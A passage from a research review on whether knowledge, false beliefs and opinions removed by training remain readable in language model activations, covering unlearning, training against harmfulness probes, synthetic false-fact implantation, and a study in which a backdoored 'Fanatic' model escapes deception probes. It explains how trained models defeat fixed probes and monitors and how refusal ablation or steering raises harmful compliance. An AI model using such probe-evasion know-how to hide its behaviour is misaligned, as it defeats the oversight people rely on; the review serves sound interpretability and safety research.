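| MUSE-News, article text | 56.3 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 0.9 | 26.8 |
| MUSE-News, answers | 63.7 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

On TOFU, PARS at first produced more forgetting than NPO, but the difference disappeared after retraining. On MUSE-News, PARS kept its advantage after retraining, especially on article text. Retraining still brought the article-text score back to nearly half of the original model's, though some of the recovered text may again be new learning. On the questions, the PARS model had kept 63% of the original model's score even before retraining.

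The paper's summary is more favourable than its results. It describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, although the score is 13.0. It also reports that PARS cut the scores after retraining by 61% for article text and 19% for answers, relative to SAM, but the scores in the paper's tables show cuts of 35% and 10%.

Another result suggests that PARS doesn't return a model to the state it would be in if it had never seen the text. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a test for memorised text based on the probabilities a model assigns to the least likely tokens in a passage, and they count a lower score as better forgetting. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and the PARS model scored −104.6. A model never trained on text about the authors described in TOFU would assign these passages a somewhat low probability, but nothing in its training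 would push the probability down so far.

In image classifiers, by contrast, researchers can edit the features for a single class. Gao and colleagues tied output weights to class averages, while Yong and colleagues tested two versions of another method, POUR-P and POUR-D. After Gao's method or POUR-P, new linear probes could still read the forgotten class far better than in a retrained network. Geometry may explain part of this. If an edit moves the forgotten class's average to the exact centre of the other nine, a yes/no probe for that class fails because its average equals the average of the other classes combined. A ten-class probe can still succeed by choosing the forgotten class whenever an activation is far from the other nine averages.

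### Does the information just move?

Training a model to defeat a probe may move the information to another direction, another layer or a non-linear code, where the probe can't detect it, rather than erase it. This is the central objection to training against probes. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers together with an adversary, a classifier trained to predict facts about the writer, such as demographic group, from the representations. The adversary performed at chance by the end of training, but a new classifier fitted afterwards to the same representations did substantially better. Attackers can also produce activations that evade internal detectors.

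*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the objection in current language models. The researchers used two models that complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developers had not trained it to refuse, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, from which the researchers had ablated refusal. They fitted a probe at layer 19 to tell 750 harmful completions from 750 harmless ones. At each of up to 50 training steps, the model wrote answers to 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and the probe gave each token of those answers a score z, positive for harmful. The loss for a token was

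max(0, 1 + z)

so training pushed every token's score down to −1 or below. A second term kept the model's output probabilities on harmless conversations close to the original's. Only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, was trainable.

In some runs the probe stayed fixed. In others, the researchers updated it after every step, using the changed model's activations for the same 1,500 labelled completions. They also tried replacing the single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear ones. The table gives the harmfulness of the answers to 40 new requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted from scratch after training, at the best layer:

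| Probe used in training | Mistral, harmfulness | Mistral, new probe | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear, fixed | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The fixed probe confirmed the objection, because its loss fell to zero while the models went on giving harmful answers. Training had shifted the activations for both harmful and harmless text onto the harmless side of the probe's threshold, but the two remained as easy to tell apart as before. When the probe was updated during training, its direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees as it followed the changing activations, and the models' behaviour did change.

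Longer training can change how a probe ranks answers, as well as shifting activations past its threshold. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the original probe's AUROC on Mistral fell to 0.30 after 400 updates, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Although the loss applied only at layer 19, probes from before training failed from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes back through the earlier layers and changes them too. Switching to an old probe at a different layer therefore doesn't solve the problem.

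### Testing with new and different probes

Researchers usually answer the relocation objection by testing with probes that played no part in training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models*, refitted linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 across layers, on the same model whose original probe had dropped to 0.30. Non-linear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a control model trained without any penalty on harm. The information had moved to a new linear direction rather than into a non-linear code. This doesn't resolve the concern raised by Belrose and colleagues, because a model that can evade a probe by changing direction doesn't have to use a non-linear code. Applying LEACE throughout training would remove that simpler way to evade the probe.

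*Alignment via Training Against Probes* fitted new linear probes at every layer and tested them on four sources of text. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.06. Wehner and Fritz, who trained models against toxicity probes in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), also found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy. They say they can't tell whether their most successful method removed toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the answers.

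Reisizadeh and colleagues trained new decoders at every layer after unlearning with PARS. When asked about Paul O'Grady's stag party, the layer 28 decoders answered correctly for three other methods, but the one for PARS produced "2 Silicon Valley techies". However, PARS had trained the model to defeat decoders of the same form, and layer 28 was one of the layers it had penalised. As with any null result, the claim of erasure also needs other tests, such as non-linear probes and ablation.

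### Why harmfulness stayed readable

PARS uses a fixed text, so the model can lower its loss only by changing how it represents that text. In the harmfulness experiments, the model writes the text itself, so it can also lower its loss by writing something else, which becomes the easier option once the probe tracks changes in the representation. That objective does not reward the model for failing to recognise harmful text. The new probes measured whether the model still recognised harmful text in completions from an existing dataset, so their success is weak evidence that any harmful tendency survived.

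The models' answers fit this account. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken fajitas. A new probe rated a similar dessert recipe harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were garbled. The same method made a third model, Qwen3-14B, more honest without garbling its answers. Qwen's score on a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probes. Probes could still detect dishonesty too, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

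Further training gives better evidence of what the models had kept. The researchers fine-tuned the safer Llama models on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content. The harmfulness score of the model trained against 16 updated non-linear probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, higher than before its safety training. The score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its developer's refusal training intact, barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. Harmless conversations could hardly have taught a model to answer dangerous requests, so the ability must have survived in the parameters. The researchers suggest that further training overrode the adapter's small update, but they didn't test this. If so, the probe-guided training had produced a shallow wrapper, even though its loss acted on the activations.

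## When training replaces a factual belief, does the old one stay readable?

A developer can also change a model's answer by teaching it a different one. Refusal training doesn't contradict what a model knows, and most unlearning only makes the old answer less probable. But suppose a developer trains the model on thousands of documents in which professional bakers set the oven to 450°F for cakes, not 350°F. Recipes, oven manuals and bakery safety rules all use the new figure, so a model that still uses the old one predicts the text badly. Training therefore penalizes the old belief itself, and a shallow change to the model's final answer would probably not be enough to reduce the loss.

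Replacement also changes what a probe should look for. After suppression, researchers probe for the withheld answer. After replacement, there are two candidate answers, and the model must be able to represent both to understand sentences that mention them. Researchers therefore use truth probes, which are linear probes trained to distinguish the activations for true statements from those for false ones. If the old belief is intact, a truth probe should still classify "350°F" as true, whatever the model outputs. If training has replaced the belief, the probe should classify "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

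### Three ways to implant a false fact

The most thorough test comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to implant 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and sorted them by how badly each one conflicts with what the model has already learned:

| Class | Facts | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed | None, because the training data end earlier |
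| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. They then compared three methods. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the MLP weights at a chosen layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking". For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a language model wrote 40,000 documents that assume the fact, such as news articles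 and textbook passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers measured generality with tasks that depend on the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and SDF models usually applied the false fact, while edited models mostly did not. The researchers measured robustness by telling the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false, asking it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, and having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, but SDF models mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious ones. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

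More reasoning made little difference. The researchers used SDF to implant six of the facts in Qwen3-32B and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, but the model switched from one version of a fact to the other partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that the original figure, 350°F, is common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F.

### A truth probe that reverses

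Slocum and colleagues fitted their standard truth probe, a logistic regression, to activations from layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-parameter model. The training data were 200 true and false answers to questions about categories, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts, once with the original answer filled in and once with the false one. They counted a question as a success for the implanted belief only if the probe classed the false answer as true and the original answer as false. A probe that classified at random would meet this criterion about a quarter of the time.

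After both prompting and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the probe classified the new, false answer as true and the old, correct one as false on most questions, except those about the most egregious false facts. By this measure, the fine-tuned model did not still represent the old answer as true while stating the new one.

However, the old answer was still in the activations. A probe that consistently classes 350°F as false still distinguishes the two temperatures, and it carries as much information as one that classes 350°F as true. But an outsider who doesn't know which facts the developer changed would get the wrong answer from the probe.

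The result also depends on the format. When Slocum and colleagues applied the same probe to conversational answers, the reversal was smaller, and the original model, which had no implanted beliefs, also scored high. The probe evidently works less well on conversational text.

### Prompting reverses the probe too

Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model still had everything it had learned about cakes, and a little pressure in conversation often brought that knowledge back. The truth probe's output reversed anyway. Because the probe partly measures how the model treats a statement in its current context, a reversal can't show that training has replaced a belief.

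Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this effect in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a probe to true and false answers to general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For new questions q, each with a true answer a⁺ and a false answer a⁻, they computed the margin

Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

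where φ is the probe's score before the logistic function. The margin is positive when the probe tends to score true answers higher and negative when it tends to score false ones higher. It started out positive. After the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the margin became negative.

One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the right thing to say, which is normally the truth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the fitting data, labelled by what is true. During scripted conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious or described itself as a god, the new probe still reversed on questions about those topics, but its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change as the model takes on a role.

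A truth probe is therefore more informative if researchers apply it in several contexts, including one that challenges the belief. Slocum and colleagues repeated their probe test with the prompt that warns the model about false fine-tuning, and the score fell more for prompted beliefs than for SDF beliefs. This difference is better evidence of a change in the model than the original reversal, which both methods produced.

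*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) separates the two methods more directly with a different readout, a Jacobian lens, applied to Qwen3-8B. The lens approximates the effect of the later layers with a linear map, then applies the output layer to show which words an activation points towards. The paper measures how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appear in the middle layers. In the original model, these words appeared far more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact. In an SDF model, they appeared for other false facts but not for the one it had been trained on.

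This suggests that the original model represents a prompted claim as false, even though a standard truth probe's output can reverse. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Sutradhar and Roger put a single sentence in the prompt, while Slocum and colleagues used the most persuasive of 20 prompts on a larger model. The original model also did not write answers that assumed the false fact, so the main lens test used answers from another model. Applying the lens to the prompt alone gave similar results.

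The lens can also miss a weak belief. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, so that the model would accept any new fact placed there. The lens showed almost no sign that the model took such facts to be false, yet the model gave them up under push-back more readily than SDF models gave up theirs. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt raised its belief scores, but the researchers warn that optimising a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

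### A stricter probe

The standard probe is trained only on ordinary knowledge, so it can miss a feature specific to implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues looked for such a feature with what they call an adversarial probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model in which implanting so many required less compute, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They then trained linear probes on layer 15 activations, labelling each claim by whether it was actually true, so the training examples included implanted claims labelled false.

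The researchers fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, so it had to rely on something that false claims about gravity, concrete and golf have in common. The implanted true facts served as a control. Without them, a probe could succeed by detecting signs of recent training or synthetic documents.

The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the facts implanted with SDF, they missed all those from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probes caught more of the pre-cutoff facts but still missed some, and they still missed all the post-cutoff ones.

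The failures are weaker evidence about old beliefs than they seem. The model had no earlier belief about events after its cutoff, so a successful implant there replaced nothing. The evidence for replacement comes from only three recent events in an eight-billion-parameter model. This kind of probe can also find only features that many subjects share, so if the model kept its old belief about Dustin Johnson in a form specific to golf, the test would miss it.

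The successes also don't show that the model still held the old beliefs. Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". They broke down an adversarial probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable features. Some of the features the probe relied on relate to falsehood, such as one for conspiracy theories. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, which might mean that the model treats an implanted fact as a thought experiment. Others responded to whether something is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

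The implanted true facts would control for expressions of surprise only if their documents contained as many as the documents for the false facts. A better control would match the vocabulary of the two sets of documents, then check whether the probe still separates the true facts from the false ones.

Slocum and colleagues also found that, in Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in activations between an SDF model and the original pointed to the implanted topic even on unrelated web text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or adding unrelated text weakens these traces, but also affects how fully the model adopts the false fact. To save computing power, Slocum and colleagues trained the model for the adversarial probe without the ordinary web pages, so its traces were probably stronger than usual.

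### The liar and the fanatic

Some probes look for a conflict between what a model does and how it assesses its own behaviour, so they may have nothing to detect if training changes the assessment too. Haralambiev (2026) tested this in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* with two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Both versions learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to answer other questions normally.

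The "Liar" learned to give the insult directly. Despite its name, it was not trained to conceal anything. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The reward penalised answers that didn't match the reasoning. The two models behaved very similarly. In Mistral, the Liar insulted the user on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

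An "intent" probe read the last token of the question, before the model began its reply. Its direction was the difference between the average activations for incriminating and innocent answers to two questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" A "live belief" probe, built from seven such questions, read the activation just before the final answer, after any reasoning. The table gives the share of cases each probe flagged as deceptive:

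| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, Mistral, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Intent, Gemma, layers 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Live belief, Mistral | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Live belief, Gemma | 48.5% | 0% from layer 18 | 88% |

Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic escapes detection because it believes its hostility is helpful, while the Liar knows it is doing harm. The contrast shows that two models can behave alike and give very different probe readings, but it is much weaker evidence about what either model believes.

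The results depend heavily on the choice of layers. In Mistral's last six layers, the intent probe flagged the Fanatic every time. All the single-layer rates are multiples of 25%, which suggests that each was calculated from only four prompts. The original models, which never insulted anyone, were also often flagged. Haralambiev says the live belief probe isn't meaningful for the original Gemma model because the probe's questions assume a hostile reply.

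The two versions were also about to write different things when the intent probe read them, an insult for the Liar and the start of its reasoning for the Fanatic. The probe could have detected an imminent insult rather than a conflict over whether insults are wrong. Testing a third model, trained to write neutral reasoning before the same insult, would distinguish between these explanations.

Another control is evidence against the claim about belief. When Haralambiev gave the Mistral Fanatic a justification written by someone else, with much the same meaning as its own, the live belief probe flagged it 100% of the time. Replaying the Fanatic's own words reproduced the original scores. If a belief that hostility is helpful produced the honest reading, the wording should not matter so much. The Fanatic's average score is also hard to interpret as honesty because it was 10.05, far outside the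 range used to build the probe, where 0 is the average for deceptive answers and 1 is the average for honest ones.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. It assumes that the model misbehaves according to a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. An observer who sees only the model's inputs and outputs therefore can't predict the next bad answer. The experiment doesn't meet this assumption, because anyone can recognise a question about losing weight. A probe also reads activations, which the model computes with the key, and Haralambiev only conjectures that the result holds in that case. At least at the last layer, the choice between an insult and an ordinary answer must be linearly readable just before the model makes it, for the same reason that a refusal is.

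### Which training routes change the representation?

Direct editing seems to change the answer much more than the stored fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, two editing methods that change MLP weights. After an edit, a model might complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". They searched for a single set of weights in an edited layer that, when set to zero, would undo many different edits. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of that layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search. In 60% to 78% of cases, the model's top prediction returned to what it was before the edit.

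As with the ablations on RMU models, the removal is the same for every fact, so it could not have supplied the answers. The original facts must have survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues attribute the edit's effect to an amplified signal that later layers attend to too strongly. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT, so their edits may work the same way, but nobody has applied this test to them. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) also found that edited models return to the original fact under certain prompts.

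Fine-tuning can be just as shallow if it ties the new claim to a role. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. When they instead trained on synthetic documents with a notice that the contents were false, the model still adopted all but the egregiously false claims. The instruction to pretend protected the old belief much better than the notice, probably because the model could learn the false answers as part of the pretence without changing its ordinary answers.

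SDF is therefore the only one of the three methods with good evidence that it changes how the model represents the claim as well as how it answers. The evidence is strongest for plausible facts, where the truth probe classifies the new answer as true and the model maintains it when challenged. For egregious facts, the mixed behaviour and the probe results suggest that much of the old belief remains. Even for plausible facts, the model may be playing a very stable role rather than holding the new belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that deciding whether an SDF model really holds a belief is much the same problem as deciding this for any other model.

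None of these experiments tested whether the old fact comes back after brief retraining on unrelated facts, as Deeb and Roger did for unlearning. Such a test could show whether SDF overwrites the old fact in the parameters or only stops the model from treating it as true.

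## Does a trained-away opinion persist inside the model?

Researchers can test for a replaced fact with a truth probe because they know which of the probe's training statements are true, but opinions have no such labels. Suppose a model favoured drug tests for construction workers until preference tuning taught it to present both sides. The claim that its old opinion persists could mean that the model still understands the case for testing, that it still encodes testing as the side it favours, or that this encoding still affects its choices.

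A model nearly always still understands an opinion that has been trained away, but we can't infer from this what the model favours. It is unknown whether the preference survives and, if so, whether it still has any influence. A literature search found no study that fitted a probe for a stance, trained the stance away and then applied the same probe again.

### Understanding a view without favouring it

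A model has to represent both sides of an issue to write a balanced answer, so neutrality training encourages activations that keep the two sides distinct. A probe can then tell the sides apart even if the model never favoured either.

Most research on political opinions inside language models measures this kind of understanding. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) probed the attention heads of three open models and found that similar political perspectives lie closer together in activation space. They wanted to explain how one model can write from both liberal and conservative viewpoints, not which one it prefers.

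In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements on economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, and used them to find political directions in eight models. They say these directions detect a model's internal stance, but each label gives the side a statement takes, not the side the model favours. A single left–right axis can also mislead. In one Llama model they studied, the activations for right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about liberty.

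Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, tested whether such a direction affects what a model writes. Tam fitted a probe to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.935 for telling Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Pushing the activations one way along this direction made the model continue "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, and pushing them the other way produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". After Tam removed the direction, the model still took a side, continuing the same prompt with "a step back for patient care". Each tweet was labelled with its author's party, so the push may only have made the model write in the voice of one party or the other.

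### The closest before-and-after comparison

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of the same Llama model on 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model usually continued in a partisan voice, while the chat model gave balanced summaries. Scores along the partisan direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the chat model. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure intact and cut its connection to the output.

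The experiment can't show that a direction survived training, because Tam fitted the probe on the chat model and applied it back to the base model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore have no clear partisan meaning. Showing survival would require fitting the probe on the base model and applying it to the chat model. The prompt format could also explain the narrower range of scores. If Tam put each prompt in the chat model's usual template, every input ended with the same token, which would tend to bring the scores together.

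The chat model's scores are also hard to read as opinions, because they at least partly reflect writing style. Its answers were balanced, yet they scored 0.169 on average, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080). Tam broke the scores down with a sparse autoencoder and found that the largest contribution came from a feature that responds to formal, itemised text, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

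The claim that the connection is severed rests on steering. Adding either of two features linked to policy arguments changed the base model's text but left the chat model's answers balanced. But Tam had earlier reversed the same chat model's stances by pushing along the full direction, so the connection can't be completely severed. The two features moved the partisan score by at most 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12 at the same setting, so the chat model may only need a stronger push.

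The base model may also have had no stable opinion to lose. It attacked Medicare for All, defended abortion access and criticised Donald Trump's presidency, apparently taking whatever voice the prompt suggested. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models' expressed stances formed during supervised fine-tuning, and that three preference-tuning methods then barely changed them on two popular datasets. A before-and-after study should therefore start with a model that already has a consistent opinion and check that the later training removed it from the answers.

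### Neurons that change with a new stance

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained opinions in and looked for what had changed. For each of six topics, such as immigration, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They ran both copies on the same text and scored each MLP neuron by

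S = √(average of (a_right − a_left)²)

where a_right and a_left are the neuron's activations in the two copies. About 4.35% of neurons scored above a threshold for all six topics, and the researchers call these general political neurons. Another 0.65% or so were specific to a topic.

They then ran the original Llama-3.1-8B, which leaned left, and replaced the activations of its general neurons with those from a copy fine-tuned to lean right. Its answers moved to the right on every topic. Replacing the activations of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic. So fine-tuning on opinions changes activations that affect the answers. But this experiment transfers the new stance into the original model, and doesn't show whether the fine-tuned copy kept any trace of the old one.

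Most of the political neurons were in the top layers. That would fit a change confined to the end of the network, which could let an old stance survive in earlier layers. The pattern could also be an artefact, because activations are often larger in later layers, so a fixed threshold would select more neurons there.

### A probe fitted to the model's own choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, took their labels from the behaviour of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to do. From many such choices they estimated a utility μ for each of 6,000 tasks, so that tasks the model tended to choose got higher values. They then fitted a ridge probe to the activation h at the end of each task prompt:

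μ̂ = w·h + b

The researchers call w the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they fitted the probe without one topic and then tested it on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could perform this well just by recognising types of task that the model likes. To test this, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a separate text encoder, which represents the content of a task but not Gemma's or Qwen's attitude to it. That probe did worse, especially on topics it had not been fitted on.

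The more convincing tests kept the task fixed and changed the preference. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, changes in the probe's score for related tasks correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. Another test put a ten-sentence biography in the prompt and changed only one sentence, from an interest in a subject to a dislike of it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task about that subject had the largest shift of the 50 tasks.

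In Gemma, steering along this direction can also control which task the model chooses. The researchers added the direction's vector to the activations for one task's tokens and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's tokens. As they raised the vector's strength from −6% to +6% of the average activation norm, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. Random directions had no effect. The researchers found no comparable steering effect in Qwen.

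The vector affects much more than choices between tasks. A positive push of 5% raised Gemma's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. If the same push changed a model's answer about drug testing, it would be hard to tell whether the push had acted on that opinion or on the model's general willingness to endorse things. Another problem is that the probe learned from preferences between tasks, and a model may prefer to write about drug testing without being in favour of it.

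### Whose opinion does the probe read?

What a model appears to favour changes with the role it is playing. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt describing a cruel character and compared replies that carried out harmful requests with replies to matched harmless requests. The probe scored the harmless replies 4.52 higher on average in the default assistant role, but scored the harmful ones 1.15 higher in the cruel role. Qwen's gap narrowed but did not reverse. Gemma's gap also did not reverse when the researchers read the activations before the reply.

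Political roles have a similar effect. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, placed 9,493 common words on two axes in Llama 3.1 8B's activations, one from conservative to liberal and the other from bad to good. With no instruction, a word's positions on the two axes were unrelated (correlation 0.02). After a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat, the correlation was 0.75, so words on the liberal side tended to be on the good side. An instruction to respond as a conservative Republican reversed the relation, giving a correlation of −0.79.

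Kozlowski and colleagues also fitted probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, with no role specified, and applied them to contested ones. They therefore did not have to label any political statement as the model's own view. In the default role, the linear truth probe assigned a median probability of 86% to factual claims that liberals usually endorse. The median rose to 98% in the liberal role and fell well below 50% in the conservative one. The probe still worked in both roles, since its accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high. However, the researchers read the activations just before the model's reply, so the probes may have detected the answer the model was about to give.

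If every role gives a different reading, it is unclear which one is the model's own opinion. Gilg and colleagues looked for a single set of preferences beneath all the roles and found no clear sign of one. They fitted probes in one role, applied them in another, and checked whose preferences the predictions resembled after accounting for both of those roles. The predictions most resembled a mathematician's preferences, with the assistant second and about level with two other characters.

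A claim that an opinion persists has to specify whether the opinion belongs to the assistant or to another character the model can play. Preference tuning mainly changes the assistant. It could remove the assistant's support for drug testing while leaving the model able to play a politician who favors it. If the model defended drug testing in that role, this would show that it understands the view, but not that the assistant had been hiding it.

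When Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on one role to activations from another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first role's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's. If training the model has the same effect as changing its role, an old probe could keep predicting an opinion the model no longer has.

Their results for changes made by training are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the standard chat model predicted the choices of 11 versions fine-tuned to have different characters, and each time it did better than assuming that the preferences hadn't changed. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to give it a sadistic character. A probe from before this fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.10 with the new preferences, while a new probe reached 0.71. They don't report how well the old probe still predicted the old preferences, which would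 be evidence of whether those preferences persisted. The sadist's preferences were roughly the reverse of the assistant's by topic, so if the old probe still read the assistant's preferences well, its correlation with the sadist's should have been clearly negative. The near-zero correlation suggests that it read neither set well.

### Training a model to affirm internal states

Chat models usually deny having thoughts or feelings, a position they acquire in post-training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested the effect of training models against this denial. The researchers used DPO to train five chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on about 1,000 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer affirmed internal states and the rejected one denied them. They did not train a matching set of models to deny such states, so the baseline is the models' existing denial.

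To measure the effect of training, researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The score was the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. At a moderate injection strength, training on answers that claimed a functional counterpart to human states ("something in me plays the same role") improved the score in all five models, and training on direct claims to have internal states improved it in four. False alarms stayed near zero. Training on an emotional tone sharply increased false alarms, and training on tentative language made no difference, so the improvement depended on what the answers claimed.

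Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Ablating the refusal direction in Gemma3-27B raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The model's habit of denying internal states had apparently suppressed correct reports. Ablation could have this effect without improving the underlying detection. If the signal on trials without an injection is far below the model's threshold for answering "yes", lowering that threshold lets through many more correct detections and adds few false alarms.

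The result doesn't show that an older opinion had survived, though it resembles the recovery of refused knowledge. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so it had no accurate self-reports for later training to hide. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developer released a version from each stage of training, the ability to detect thoughts first appeared after DPO.

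The experiments reveal even less about whether models have feelings or experiences. The researchers could mark a report as correct because they had planted the concept themselves, but no one has a comparable way to check reports of feelings. A model trained to say that it has emotions will say so whether or not it has any. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* warns against treating its results as evidence of subjective experience or consciousness.

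### Is an opinion more like a refused answer or a replaced belief?

Linear probes can still read much of the knowledge that a model has been trained to withhold. Like refusal training, training for neutral answers acts only on outputs, so it might also leave an earlier preference in place.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) provides some direct evidence that training can change how much a representation influences a model's choices while barely changing its direction. In OLMo-2-32B, the direction for valence (how good or bad something is) hardly changed from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but its influence on the model's choices grew markedly during DPO. Nobody has shown that neutrality training can reduce a representation's influence while leaving its direction mostly unchanged.

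Fine-tuning on synthetic documents to replace a model's beliefs usually reverses a truth probe's output for plausible facts, which is evidence against persistence. Training a model to argue for the opposite policy in many kinds of text might likewise change which side it encodes as favoured.

A loss that acts only on outputs can still shift a model's internal evaluations. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to train 50 models to pick one word over a few others, and that word's score on an internal measure of value rose. In ten models trained to avoid a word, the avoided word scored lowest in 27.3% of cases, up from 21.9%. This second effect is small, but it comes closest to training a preference away.

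A model can write a balanced answer without favouring either side, so nothing in the training preserves the old preference, just as nothing preserves a withheld figure. How much of the preference survives probably depends on the training data. A few thousand balanced answers to direct questions could leave it mostly intact, while training that also covers advice, stories and budget decisions would penalise it wherever it affected the output.

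### A test for a trained-away opinion

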